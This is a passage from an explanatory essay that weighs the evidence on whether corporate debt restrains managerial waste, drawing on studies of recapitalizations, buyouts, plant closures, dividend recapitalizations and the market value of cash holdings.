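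Masulis's 1983 study, *The Impact on Firm Value of Capital Structure Change, Some Estimates*, tried to measure several effects at once. He modeled the return on each exchange offer mainly as a function of the change in the firm's debt, scaled by its existing senior securities, and the change in its tax savings. The model explained 55% of the variation in returns, and he concluded that the results supported a tax effect, an information effect and a transfer of wealth from existing lenders. A control effect would be hard to separate from these in his model, because a debt increase that saves more tax also constrains managers more.

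### Existing lenders

When a firm borrows more, its old loans become riskier, and the existing lenders get no compensation unless their loan terms protect them. Shareholders can then gain at those lenders' expense without any increase in the firm's total value. Masulis's results suggest that this happened in exchange offers.

A transfer of wealth from existing lenders is unlikely to be the main reason for shareholders' gains. If a firm has $100m of stock and $40m of old debt, a 14% gain for shareholders would require the lenders to lose 35% of their money. Even the smaller gain in Handa and Radhakrishnan's sample would require a loss of about 14%. Handa and Radhakrishnan found that bondholders' wealth fell, but not significantly, and Gupta and Rosenthal found no losses to existing bondholders. With 42 firms, a loss of a few percent could go undetected, so a transfer from lenders may account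 for some of the gain.

### The chance of a takeover

Jensen's theory assumes that managers like to control cash, so it needs to explain why some would voluntarily give it up. The usual answer is that they feared losing their jobs in a takeover. If so, the firms that took on the most debt were often those whose share prices already depended on what a raider would do, which makes their price reactions harder to interpret as evidence for the theory.

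Making a takeover less likely should normally lower the share price. In 68 cases where a firm bought out a single large shareholder, often in return for a promise not to bid, its shares fell by an average of 4.8%. Jensen attributed the fall to the lost chance of a takeover premium. Shares rose when firms announced defensive recapitalizations, so investors must have expected gains that outweighed this loss, perhaps from better management, lower taxes or a higher bid. Giddy notes that many firms that recapitalized to escape a takeover were later acquired anyway, and investors may have expected that.

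The oilman T. Boone Pickens had bid for Unocal through his company Mesa, and Jensen himself wrote a 1985 article titled "When Unocal Won Over Pickens, Shareholders and Society Lost". Unocal's 35% gain therefore does not show that its shareholders got the best outcome available to them.

*Debt and Corporate Performance*, a study of firms that escaped takeover bids, found superior stock returns over the following five years among the targets that raised their debt most. Those that raised it least and were never taken over lost value. The study concluded that debt had committed managers to the improvements a raider would have made. But managers chose how much to borrow, and those who already had a good plan may have been the most willing to take on debt payments.

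### What managers know

Investors may also treat a change in debt as information about the firm's value. Managers who expect strong cash flow can safely promise to pay interest, and managers who think their stock is cheap have a reason to buy it back. If a firm sells stock to repay its debt, investors may suspect that its managers expect weak cash flow or think the stock is overpriced. On this account, investors learn from a change in debt how much the firm was already worth, and the debt has no effect on how managers spend.

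The share-price losses at firms that cut their debt fit this explanation better than Jensen's. Lie et al. (2001) report that studies after Masulis's generally interpreted the fall in price as a sign that managers expected poor cash flow. Dybevik, in *Leverage-reducing exchange offers and managerial incentives*, found that most of a sample of 151 firms that made such offers between 1980 and 1993 were in financial distress. A firm that can barely pay its lenders has no surplus cash to waste, so investors had little reason to worry that lower debt would weaken discipline on managers.

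*Equity for Debt Exchanges and Security Returns* reports that share prices fell only temporarily after equity-for-debt exchanges. Prices should have stayed down if investors had lost a lasting check on managers or learned bad news about the firm, so this result counts against both explanations. It suggests that the sudden supply of new shares may have pushed prices down for a while. The study found larger falls where firms issued more stock, although this did not account for the whole decline.

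Smith's survey also includes evidence against the signaling account. If investors react to what managers may be hiding, selling risky bonds should lower the share price more than selling safe ones, because a risky bond's value depends more on how the firm does. Two studies that sorted bond sales by credit rating did not find this pattern.

Investment announcements also pose a problem for Jensen's account. In the results Smith collected, shares rose by 1.0% on average when firms announced more capital spending (510 cases) and fell by 1.1% when they announced less (111 cases). If most firms had too much cash, investors should have welcomed the cuts. Jensen conceded that this result, which held in every industry except oil, was inconsistent with his theory. He suggested that firms announcing changes in investment tend not to have free cash flow. That may be so, but his reading of the 32 estimates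 assumes that the average firm does have it.

### Payouts at firms with good and poor opportunities

The best way to separate control from signaling is to compare price reactions across firms, because preventing waste should matter mainly at firms with few good projects, while a signal about future cash flow should matter at any firm. In 1989 Larry Lang and Robert Litzenberger made this comparison for large changes in dividends. They treated firms with a Tobin's Q below 1 as likely to overinvest, and found that the average price reaction was significantly larger at those firms than at firms with a higher Q. They concluded that the evidence favored the overinvestment explanation over signaling.

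In 1992 Keith Howe, Jia He and Wenchi Kao applied the same test to two kinds of one-time payment, special dividends and repurchases through tender offers. They found no relation between Q and the price reaction. Jensen's theory predicts a gain from one-time payments too, but only at firms that would have wasted the money. The finding therefore counts against his theory, even though a special dividend, unlike a higher regular dividend, is not a continuing promise.

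The premium in a tender offer might have hidden such a difference, but special dividends carry no premium. Lang and Litzenberger's result could also arise because a dividend increase is bigger news at a firm from which investors expected little. Together, the two studies give Jensen's explanation of payout announcements only modest support.

Asset sales allow a similar comparison, because a firm that sells a division receives cash that managers can either keep or pay out. Lang, Annette Poulsen and René Stulz reported in 1995 that the average share price rose on the announcement of a sale only if the firm planned to pay out the proceeds. Investors seem to have discounted cash that stayed under managers' control.

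Firms did not choose at random between keeping the money and paying it out. The typical seller in the study had been doing badly, and some firms used the proceeds to repay lenders. For a firm close to default, finding a buyer and satisfying its lenders is good news regardless of how its managers would otherwise have used the cash. The result agrees with Jensen's prediction about retained cash, but investors' relief that firms avoided default could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

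## How firms behaved after taking on heavy debt

When Phillips and Unocal announced their restructurings, investors had to guess how the debt would change managers' spending. Economists later compared firms' accounts before and after borrowing. Jensen's theory predicts that spending will fall and that most of the dropped projects will be bad ones, but accounts rarely show which projects a firm gave up.

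### Spending after leveraged recapitalizations

In 1993 David and Diane Denis published a study of 39 proposed leveraged recapitalizations, 29 of which went through between 1984 and 1988. From the year before a completed deal to the year after it, the median firm's undistributed cash flow (roughly, what it kept after paying taxes, lenders and shareholders) fell by 31%, and its capital spending fell by 35%. Total assets also fell, while operating performance improved by 21%.

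After the deals, the new debt payments left the firms with only enough cash flow to cover about two-thirds of their previous capital investment. To keep investing at the old rate, they would have had to raise the rest from outside investors.

Denis and Denis used share prices to judge whether the lost projects had been worth having. In the five years before the recapitalization, these firms' shares tended to fall when they announced new capital spending, whereas the average company's shares rose on such news. Investors apparently thought the firms were already investing too much. Afterwards the firms announced an average of only 0.3 investments a year each, down from 1.2, and their shares no longer moved significantly on the news. At that rate 29 firms together announce about nine investments a year, too few to show whether the remaining projects were good, so the price falls before the deals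 are better evidence.

The spending cuts were also correlated with the shareholders' gains, as Jensen would expect. But larger debts reduce taxes more, so the correlation doesn't show that the cuts produced the gains.

A 1998 study by M. Mark Walker is less favorable to the theory. He looked at 39 recapitalizations from 1985 to 1989 and found that, before the deals, the firms had generated more spare cash than similar firms but had not spent significantly more on capital investment. They could still have been overinvesting, since a whole industry can do so, as the oil companies did. The firms' operating performance rose from the year before the deal to the year after it, then fell back. That decline is a bigger problem for the theory, because managers can raise profits for a year or two by putting off maintenance or advertising, and at first the accounts look much as they would if the managers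 had stopped wasting money.

### Borrowing under threat of takeover

Many of these firms borrowed because someone was trying to buy them. Carter Hawley Hale, a department store company, announced a special payout of $325m after the retailer Limited made a hostile offer for it. Interco paid out $2.4bn in cash and securities to fight off the Rales brothers, and the payout left it with debt equal to 157% of the book value of its assets.

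Raiders look for firms that waste money, so their targets have more to cut than other firms. A hostile bid also frightens managers, who may cut spending to raise the share price whether or not they borrow. Suppose the threat alone would have led managers to cut capital spending by 25%, and the interest payments led them to cut another 10% of the original level. A study that compares the year before with the year after will show a drop of 35%, and readers could easily credit all of it to debt.

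Firms that recapitalized without a raider may differ from other firms too. Managers at CUC International recapitalized in 1989 to show investors that they expected strong cash flow. If managers like these were right about their prospects, performance would have improved even without the debt. Comparing each firm with others of the same size and industry doesn't solve this problem, because accounts don't show how frightened or confident the managers were. The ten deals in the Denis and Denis sample that fell through are not a reliable comparison either, since whatever stopped a deal, such as a successful takeover, may also have changed the firm.

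If debt leaves a firm with only enough cash for two-thirds of its old investment, the firm must cut something or raise money, whatever its managers fear or expect. Debt therefore probably caused part of the fall in spending, but it is much less certain that debt contributed to the better operating results.

### Deals that failed

Denis and Denis (1995), in *Causes of Financial Distress Following Leveraged Recapitalizations*, found that nine of 29 completed deals (31%) ended in financial distress. These nine firms performed badly, largely because their industries did, and raised surprisingly little from selling assets. Their shares also fell on news of the economic and regulatory events that shut down the market for highly leveraged deals. The distressed deals were no more likely than the others to have several features that earlier research had linked to poor design. Denis and Denis therefore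 attributed the distress mainly to unexpected economic and regulatory changes.

This explanation is a better defense of the people who designed the deals than of debt. A firm without debt would have suffered the same fall in sales, but it could not have defaulted. Jensen's remedy also relies on selling divisions to someone who can use them better. In a downturn the most likely buyers are other firms in the same industry, which are short of money too.

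Nine failures are also too few to rule out that the recapitalizations were badly designed. Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein concluded in 1993 that the market for junk bonds (high-yield, high-risk debt) had led to unsustainable debts in the buyouts of the 1980s. Recapitalizations also relied on junk bonds. If lenders had lent too freely, some of the distress was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the 1990 recession.

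A deal could lead to distress without destroying value. Andrade and Kaplan (1997), in *How Costly is Financial (not Economic) Distress*, studied 31 highly leveraged deals of the 1980s that later ran into trouble. All of the firms still had positive operating margins when the trouble began, and most had higher margins than the median firm in their industry, so debt caused their distress. The firms' value, adjusted for the market or the industry, rose slightly from before the deal to the end of their distress. The gains from the deals seem to have roughly covered the costs of distress.

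Andrade and Kaplan found that distressed firms cut capital spending unexpectedly, sold assets they would rather have kept, and went through expensive delays in restructuring, mostly before they filed for bankruptcy. Even when a firm's total value rises slightly, some of its investors can lose a lot. Shareholders kept the cash they had received at the start, while lenders had to accept whatever their loans turned out to be worth.

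### Kroger and Safeway

A leveraged buyout adds debt, but it also puts a few investors in control, and they usually replace the board and give managers a large stake. A leveraged recapitalization can add debt without these other changes, so comparing the two helps to show whether debt alone changes how a firm behaves.

The supermarket chains Safeway and Kroger provide such a comparison. The investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) bought Safeway in a leveraged buyout in 1986. By 1988 KKR was trying to buy Kroger, which had more than 1,300 supermarkets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoppers May Pay the Price of Mergers*. Kroger rejected the bid, which Progressive Grocer's *Grocery's Greatest Stories Part 2* puts at $5.03bn, and borrowed heavily to pay its shareholders a large dividend.

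Denis (1994), in *Organizational Form and the Consequences of Highly Leveraged Transactions*, compared what Kroger and Safeway did after taking on heavy debt. Only Safeway had also changed its managers' ownership stakes, its board and its executive pay. Denis found large differences in how the two chains restructured and how much value they created. Safeway's managers raised cash in more productive ways, which he attributed to their better incentives and KKR's closer monitoring.

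This result is consistent with Jensen's argument about debt. Interest payments force a manager to find cash, but he can do that either by closing his worst stores or by no longer refurbishing his best ones. A manager with a large stake in the company has a reason to close the worst stores, and a board run by the main investor is more likely to notice if he doesn't.

A comparison of two companies whose deals came two years apart can't be conclusive. Safeway's ownership, board and pay all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Some of the shareholders' gains may also have come at employees' expense, since Progressive Grocer notes that many Safeway workers lost their jobs after the buyout. Defensive recapitalizations may be a weak test of debt's effects, as Kroger's case shows. Its managers rejected KKR's offer and kept their existing board and pay arrangements,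 so they took on the debt without the other changes KKR had made at Safeway.

### Sealed Air's special dividend

The strongest case for debt is Sealed Air, a maker of packaging such as plastic bubbles and padded envelopes, where nobody new took control. It began 1989 with over $54m in cash and only $33m of debt. That June it borrowed $307m to help pay shareholders a special dividend of $40 a share, or almost $330m, which was close to 90% of the market value of its stock.

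According to McGraw Hill's textbook case *Sealed Air Corporation*, the company's operating profit rose by 70% in the five years after it took on heavy debt, while its assets grew by only 9%. Profit per dollar of assets therefore rose by about 56%. The company's shares rose by 10% when it announced the deal and beat the market by 400% over five and a half years. Before the deal, the company had done no better than the rest of its industry.

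Wruck (1994), in *Financial Policy, Internal Control, and Performance*, traced the improvement at Sealed Air to changes managers made inside the company. They set a new objective, changed how they paid people, and reorganized manufacturing and investment decision-making. She concluded that managers had deliberately used debt to disrupt the status quo. Giddy's *The Leveraged Recap Of Sealed Air Corp* quotes a senior vice president who recalled that people there had seen cash as "free and abundant". Patents had protected the company from competition for years, so it had never had to worry about costs.

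This differs from the mechanism Jensen emphasized, because Sealed Air's chief executive, Dermot Dunphy, already wanted to pay out the cash and had decided against spending it on a second-rate acquisition. He and his colleagues needed a crisis to persuade everyone else in the company to change. The managers were also shareholders, so they received part of the dividend. The case shows that debt can help managers who want to be efficient, but it provides much less evidence about how debt affects managers who don't.

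The size of the debt may not explain all of Sealed Air's success. The company had started a program to improve manufacturing efficiency less than a year before it borrowed, so some of the gains might have happened anyway. Giddy also reports that the bank loan severely limited capital spending. Some of the restraint therefore came from the loan's terms, which would have applied even in a year when the company had plenty of cash left after paying interest.

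The constraint was temporary. Eight years after the dividend, Sealed Air had cut its debt to about $78m, or 21% of its capital, and was under pressure to decide what to do next, according to the magazine CFO. A company that responds well to debt earns enough to repay it, and its managers then have spare cash again unless the company borrows and pays shareholders once more.

### Which plants closed and which divisions got money

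Company accounts show how much managers cut in total but not which operations they cut. *Capital Structure and Product Market Behavior* (1995) used confidential Census data on individual American factories for 1979–1990. Kovenock and Phillips chose ten manufacturing industries, including gypsum, flat glass and mattresses, in which at least one of the four largest firms had gone through a leveraged buyout or recapitalization. They compared 40 firms that had borrowed heavily with more than 800 that hadn't.

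Heavy debt on its own did not significantly predict plant closures after controls for productivity and market structure, but it did in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the output. This fits Jensen's theory well, because he expected waste to survive mainly where competition was weak. But closing a plant in a concentrated industry can also raise prices, so shareholders might gain at customers' expense even if the plant had been worth running.

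Heavily indebted firms were more likely to close plants, and productivity affected their closures more. In Kovenock and Phillips's model, an indebted firm had a 6.4% chance of closing a plant in a given year if its weakest plant was near the bottom of the productivity range, compared with 4.5% if that plant was near the top. For a firm without heavy debt, the chance was 2.9% at the bottom and less than one percentage point lower at the top.

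Their investment cuts were less selective. Kovenock and Phillips estimated how likely a firm was to invest above a 5% threshold in a given year. For firms with unproductive plants, the chance was 59.5% without heavy debt and 37.8% with it. For heavily indebted firms with highly productive plants, it was only 40.6%. These figures look more like an across-the-board cut, because if debt had mainly stopped bad investment, firms with good plants should have kept investing at close to the normal rate. But a productive plant in a shrinking industry may not need more money.

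Where indebted firms had a larger share of the market, their competitors invested more and closed fewer plants. Jensen had argued that debt helped whole industries shed excess capacity, but this response would have offset part of that effect. The response also counts against a theory that indebted firms compete more aggressively because their shareholders gain from taking risks.

Kovenock and Phillips left open whether debt caused the changes at the firms that borrowed. Those firms' plants were about 13 years old on average, compared with nine at the other firms, and that age difference alone could explain why they closed more of them. Plant productivity and how much of its capacity the industry was using seemed to explain closures and investment better than debt did.

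Debt can also change how a firm divides its investment among its businesses. *Leverage and internal capital markets* (Peyer and Shivdasani, 2001) examined 22 diversified firms that completed leveraged recapitalizations between 1982 and 1994, covering the three years before and after each deal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Debt Can Hurt Corporate Growth*. Before the deals, the firms invested more in divisions with a high Tobin's Q, the ones with the best prospects. Afterwards, a division's investment depended less on its Q and more on its current cash flow.

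For example, a firm with a 10% cost of capital might be able to afford only one of two $10m projects. One returns $11.5m next year and has an NPV of about $0.5m. The other returns $20m after four years and has an NPV of about $3.7m. A firm without debt should choose the slower project. A firm with a large loan payment due next year may have to choose the faster one, and its shareholders would then lose about $3.2m of NPV.

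Peyer and Shivdasani found that firms were worth more when their investment followed Q and less when it followed cash flow, and that the shift toward cash flow was larger at firms with more debt. But total capital spending also fell, and they judged that spending less helped the firms more than spending in worse places hurt them. This agrees with Denis and Denis's evidence that recapitalized firms had been investing too much overall. It also means the firms had been choosing sensibly among their divisions before they borrowed, so their waste came more from spending too much in total than from favoring some divisions.

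### Buyouts in the 1980s and since

Leveraged buyouts, like Safeway's, combine debt with new owners and new incentives, so studies of them measure the combined effect. The best-known early study is Kaplan's 1989 paper on management buyouts. A 2011 study by Shourun Guo, Edith Hotchkiss and Weihong Song examined later deals, and a 2014 study by Jonathan Cohn, Lillian Mills and Erin Towery used tax records.

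| Study | Deals | Source of data after the buyout | Operating results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 76 management buyouts of public companies, 1980–1986 | Published financial statements | Operating income and net cash flow rose, capital spending fell |
| Guo and colleagues | 192 buyouts of public companies, 1990–2006 | Published financial statements, where available | Gains equal to or slightly above those of comparable firms |
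| Cohn and colleagues | 317 buyouts, 1995–2007 | Corporate tax returns | Little sign of improvement |

Kaplan attributed the gains in his sample to better incentives rather than layoffs, which agrees with the comparison of Kroger and Safeway. Investors in the later deals that Guo and colleagues studied still earned high returns, but rising prices for companies in the same industry and tax savings from debt each contributed about as much to those returns as better operations did.

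Later buyouts may have improved companies less because there was less waste left to remove. By the 1990s, many public companies had already been through a decade of takeovers and debt. Guo and colleagues also found that buyers priced deals somewhat more cautiously and used less debt than in the 1980s. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined several of the earlier highly leveraged deals and found that the buyers' equity exceeded 3% of the price in only one. It concluded that the buyers had little to lose by overpaying.

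The difference may also come from the data. A private company usually publishes accounts only if it has sold bonds to the public or later returns to the stock market, and a company that returns to the market has probably done well. Cohn and colleagues found improvements, as earlier researchers had, when they looked only at buyouts with public financial statements, but the improvements largely disappeared when they used tax returns, which every company must file. Some of the gains in the older studies could therefore reflect which companies published accounts.

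That objection applies less to investment. Kovenock and Phillips used Census data that cover private as well as public firms, and they also found lower investment after the buyouts of the 1980s. The evidence that debt made firms spend less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more profitable.

Cohn and colleagues also found that companies did not reduce their debt after buyouts, even when they had the cash. Sealed Air, by contrast, had paid down its debt and ended up with room to spend. Owners who want debt to keep limiting a company's spending can keep the company in debt indefinitely, but this also leaves it vulnerable in a bad year.

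### Debt-financed payouts in private equity

Private equity firms raise funds from investors to buy companies. Sometimes a company that a fund already owns takes out a new loan and passes the money to the fund's investors, which is called a dividend recapitalization. The company keeps none of the new money and its owner doesn't change, so the deal comes closer than a buyout to changing debt alone. In the working paper *Capital Structure & Firm Outcomes*, Bhardwaj, Gupta and Howell (2025) identified 1,572 such deals among 61,628 American buyouts. The typical loan raised a company's total debt by 84%.

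Within ten years, 9.2% of these companies had gone bankrupt or restructured their debts, compared with 3.4% of similar companies that had not taken such loans. That gap probably understates the harm, because fund managers chose larger and healthier companies for the loans. Comparisons of takeover targets have the opposite problem, because the firms that borrowed were often the ones doing badly.

To get around this, Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for loans made because credit was cheap. Most such loans end up in collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), funds that buy loans to at least 100 companies and sell claims on the pool to investors. A bank setting up CLOs wants loans to fill them, so private equity firms that already work with that bank find it easier to borrow. One company's prospects can hardly determine how many CLOs a bank sets up. The researchers could therefore use a bank's CLO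 business to predict which private equity firms would arrange these payouts, and compare their companies with similar ones elsewhere.

By this method, the new debt raised the chance of distress over ten years by 22 percentage points. This estimate applies to weaker companies that could get the loan only because credit was unusually cheap. The effect on the typical company must be smaller, since only 9.2% of all the companies with these loans became distressed.

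Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether 22 points was plausible using Altman's Z-score, a standard formula that predicts failure from a company's accounts. The score includes 1.05 times the ratio of equity to liabilities. For a typical company, the new loan cut this ratio from 0.96 to 0.07, which lowers the score by about 0.93. The average gap between the scores of failed and surviving American companies was 4.93, so the loan moved the company about a fifth of the way towards failure. This matches the 22 points only loosely, because the chance of failure need not rise in a straight line as the score falls.

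Debt also made companies more likely to go public and survivors more likely to grow very fast, but wage growth at the survivors fell sharply. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because some of the estimates are too large to take literally. One implies that a loan lengthens the fund's ownership of a company by almost 13 years, when the average is under six.

The study doesn't measure capital spending, so it can't show whether the debt stopped bad projects. There may have been few to stop, because a private equity fund already controls the board and can replace managers who waste money. That leaves less for debt to correct than at a public company with scattered shareholders. By Jensen's reasoning, extra debt in these companies should bring most of the usual costs and few of the benefits.

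The payouts also created a conflict between a fund's managers and its investors. Individual buyouts with a dividend recapitalization earned higher annual returns, partly because investors got cash back sooner, but the funds that arranged them returned less overall. The early payouts made it easier for managers to raise a new fund, and Bhardwaj and colleagues think the managers then turned their attention to it. Consistent with this, the original fund later made fewer buyouts, and those earned less.

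## Large-sample studies, estimated models and surveys of managers

Firms that win large lawsuits, or borrow most of their own value to avoid a hostile takeover, are unusual. Free cash flow theory should also hold for a firm in an ordinary year, if the firm earns more than it can profitably invest. Researchers can look for waste in ordinary firms by estimating how much stock market investors value the cash those firms hold.

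### What investors pay for a dollar inside a firm

If investors expect managers to waste some of a firm's cash, an extra dollar in its bank account should raise its market value by less than a dollar. Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, devised the usual way to measure this. They took each stock's return over a year, subtracted the return on a portfolio of similar firms, and related the difference to the change in the firm's cash:

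excess return = g₀ + g₁ × (change in cash ÷ market value at the start of the year) + controls.

The return and the change in cash are both fractions of the firm's starting value, so g₁ is the dollar change in shareholder value associated with each extra dollar of cash. Suppose a firm worth $1bn adds $50m to its cash, and its shares return 3 percentage points more than those of an otherwise identical firm whose cash did not change. Its shareholders gained an extra $30m, so they valued each new dollar at 60 cents. Faulkender and Wang estimated 94 cents for the average firm, and less for firms that already had a lot of cash or debt.

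Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2005), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, applied this method to American firms from 1990 to 2003. They ranked firms by their number of takeover defenses, and separately by the share of their stock held by institutions with stakes above 5%, then compared the best-governed third with the worst. In the published version (2007), a dollar of cash was worth 42 to 88 cents at poorly governed firms and about twice as much at well-governed ones.

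They also tracked how firms used their excess cash, which they measured much as Harford had. Within five years of a year in which it had excess cash, the median firm had used up almost 30% of the excess. Firms with many takeover defenses used up more than half, while those with few kept theirs. Among firms that drew down their excess cash, those that started with more earned lower returns on assets afterwards, unless they were well governed.

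Jensen would expect this of managers whom shareholders can't easily remove. It fits less well with the idea Blanchard and colleagues took from the lawsuit awards, that managers hurry to spend cash because holding it attracts raiders. Here the managers best protected from raiders spent fastest.

Some of the missing cash may have covered losses instead of funding bad projects. *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings*, a study of American firms from 1971 to 1994, found that excess cash had little short-run effect on investment, acquisitions or payouts, and that large changes in excess cash came mainly from operating losses. A firm that is losing money runs down its cash and reports poor returns even if its managers waste nothing. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith controlled for each firm's return on assets in the previous year, which accounts for part of this problem but misses a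 decline that had only just begun.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, repeated the governance test for the same years and found a much smaller gap:

| How the firms were ranked | Original, poorly governed | Original, well governed | Repeat, poorly governed | Repeat, well governed |
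|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defenses | $0.42 | $1.62 | $0.88 | $1.23 |
| Large institutional shareholders | $0.88 | $1.27 | $1.22 | $1.37 |

Halford and colleagues came close to Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's original figures for takeover defenses only when they kept extreme values, which Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith reported trimming. When Halford and colleagues added more years, the gap between firms with and without large institutional shareholders was no longer statistically significant.

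A value of $1.62 is hard to believe in any case. An extra dollar can be worth more than a dollar if it saves the firm from raising money outside, but the saving can't exceed the cost of raising that money. Selling new shares costs a listed American firm about 6–8% of the proceeds, so an extra dollar is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.08), or $1.09. At $1.62, the average well-governed firm would lose 38 cents of every dollar it raises, more than the roughly 25 cents that a firm loses when it first sells shares to the public.

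Values below a dollar don't necessarily indicate waste either. A shareholder who pays 15% tax on dividends gets 85 cents from each dollar the firm distributes. Surplus cash in the hands of perfectly loyal managers might therefore be worth only 85 cents to him, less than the 88 cents that Halford and colleagues estimated for firms with many takeover defenses.

Their simplest check on the method was to compare the estimated value of a dollar gained with that of a dollar lost. The estimate was $1.07 in years when firms' cash rose and 15 cents in years when it fell. Among firms whose cash rose one year and fell the next, or the reverse, the estimate changed by a factor of seven. For very small changes in cash, it was over $3.

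The likely cause is one that has come up before in this literature, which is that cash arrives with news. Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, explained how the news gets into the estimate. By simple accounting,

cash flow + new outside finance = increase in other assets + increase in cash + dividends.

The usual controls hold new finance, other assets and dividends constant but leave out cash flow. If one firm's cash rose by a dollar more than another's and everything else in the equation is the same, it must have had a dollar more of cash flow. A good year is often followed by another, so investors raise the share price for both the extra dollar and the better prospects. Dasgupta and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. The longer they set good years to last, the higher the method's estimate of the value of cash.

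If good years last longer at well-governed firms, their cash will look more valuable even if no managers are wasting money. This could explain some of the governance gap.

Evidence from a different method gives the theory some support. Grüninger and Hirschvogl (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and the Value of Cash*, related the market value of 7,474 firms in 45 countries to their cash holdings and found that a dollar of cash was worth about a dollar on average. They then tested how this value changed when outsiders knew less about a firm, measured by how much analysts disagreed about its future earnings. Myers and Majluf's theory implies that cash should be worth more in such firms, because selling shares to poorly informed investors is expensive. Jensen's implies that it should be worth less, because managers can hide waste more easily. The study found that cash was worth less in these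 firms, and that it was worth more where governance was stronger. However, analysts also disagree more about firms in trouble, and investors may discount those firms' cash because they expect losses to consume it.

### Firms that kept large reserves for years

Mikkelson and Partch (2003), in *Do Persistent Large Cash Reserves Hinder Performance?*, studied firms that had kept more than a quarter of their assets in cash for five years. In the years that followed, these firms did as well as or better than both firms of similar size in the same industry and firms with a similar tendency to hold cash. They also invested more, especially in research, and grew faster. If cash tempts managers to waste it, these firms should have done badly. Their boards and ownership were not unusual and didn't explain why some did better than others.

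These results show that a large reserve is not in itself a sign of waste, contrary to what many critics of cautious corporate finance had assumed. They are weaker evidence against Jensen, because a firm that spends heavily on research and grows quickly may need all of its reserve.

The five-year requirement also excludes the firms that waste cash fastest, because their cash soon falls below a quarter of their assets. If poorly governed firms run down their reserves as fast as Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found, the firms that still have the money after five years will mostly be those that were careful with it.

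### Debt and slow growth

Large samples also offer a test of Jensen's claim that debt restrains mainly firms with poor opportunities. In *Leverage, Investment, and Firm Growth* (1996), Lang, Ofek and Stulz studied American firms in the 1970s and 1980s and found that those with more debt grew more slowly afterwards. This held for firms with a low Tobin's Q but not for firms with a high Q or firms in high-Q industries. In a 1994 draft, they reported that the link between debt and growth was economically larger than the better-known link between cash flow and growth.

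The pattern fits Jensen's prediction, and it comes from ordinary firms, few of which had just fought off a raider. But debt overhang also predicts slower growth. Suppose two hypothetical firms each have a low Q, a lot of debt and a chance to build a $50m plant. The first firm's plant would be worth $40m, and interest payments leave its managers no money to build it, which saves shareholders $10m. The second firm's plant would be worth $60m, but $15m of that would go towards making the old lenders' loans safer. New investors could expect to recover only $45m of their $50m, so nobody funds the plant and the firm gives up $10m of value. Data on debt, Q and growth would look the same for both firms.

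Lang, Ofek and Stulz concluded that debt doesn't reduce growth at firms known to have good opportunities. They acknowledged that other firms might have grown slowly partly because they passed up good projects that the market hadn't recognized or that weren't valuable enough to overcome the debt overhang.

Managers' own expectations could also produce the pattern. Managers who know that their industry is about to shrink have little need to keep borrowing power in reserve, so they may borrow more now and grow less later, even if the debt does not cause the slower growth. Lang, Ofek and Stulz found the same relation between debt and growth in the separate divisions of diversified firms. This slightly strengthens the case that debt itself slows growth, because managers choose how much to borrow for the whole firm, and the prospects of one division should influence that choice less than the prospects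 of the firm.

A firm's market value shows better than its growth whether the projects it gave up because of debt were worth having. Among American firms with few growth opportunities, those with more debt tend to be worth more relative to their assets, whereas at firms with many opportunities more debt tends to go with a lower value. The result for low-growth firms is easier to explain if debt stops bad projects there than if it mainly blocks good ones, although healthy firms may also find it easier to borrow.

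### Managers who prefer a quiet life

Jensen assumed that managers want their firms to grow. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this by looking at what managers did when they had less to fear from shareholders. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law protected the firms incorporated in that state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare plants in the same place whose parent companies were incorporated in different states. These plants faced the same local economy, so the comparison would still be fair if a state had passed its law because local business was doing badly.

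Once the threat had eased, the protected firms built fewer new plants and closed fewer old ones, whereas managers eager to expand should have built more. The firms paid higher wages, particularly to white-collar workers, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that the typical manager may prefer to avoid difficult decisions and conflict with employees rather than build an empire.

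Their result doesn't rule out empire building in firms with surplus cash, where Jensen expected it. The laws gave firms protection but no new cash, and the study averages over all kinds of firm, many of which had no surplus to spend. Legal scholars have also questioned how much the laws changed. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that they mattered little, because boards could already block a hostile bid with a poison pill, a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive for the bidder. But if managers did gain security, a preference for a quiet life would help explain some puzzling results from windfalls, because a manager who avoids effort won't rush to spend a windfall on acquisitions. The companies that kept about half of the cash the 2017 tax law freed, and didn't invest more, might have had managers of this kind.

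Debt is a much better remedy for managers who build empires than for managers who want to be left alone. Debt takes away the money that empire builders need to do harm, but the others do harm by leaving things as they are, which requires no money.

Suppose a firm would earn $100m a year if its managers closed its worst plants, but earns $80m because they prefer to keep them open. It has $40m of good projects each year. Its managers take on only the easiest $20m and pay the remaining $60m to shareholders. If the firm now borrows enough to owe $50m a year in interest and pays the loan proceeds to shareholders, the annual dividend falls to $10m and nothing else changes. If it owes $75m, the managers can still meet the payments by dropping most of their projects. They have to close plants only when interest exceeds $80m, and at that level even a well-run firm would have less than $20m left for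 its $40m of good projects.

Very heavy debt can therefore force a manager who prefers a quiet life to act, but it does the firm serious harm in the process. This would help explain why the heavily indebted firms in the Census data closed more plants but also cut investment in their productive plants.

### How a model puts a number on agency costs

Nobody can observe how much of a firm's cash its managers divert to their own purposes, but economists can estimate how much diversion would explain the way firms behave. Boris Nikolov and Toni Whited did this in 2014 with a model in which managers own only a small part of the firm, receive pay that rises with its size, and can use some of its resources for perks. They concluded that perks strongly influenced how much cash firms held and that pay linked to size mattered less. Managers took more in perks at firms with fewer large and institutional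 shareholders.

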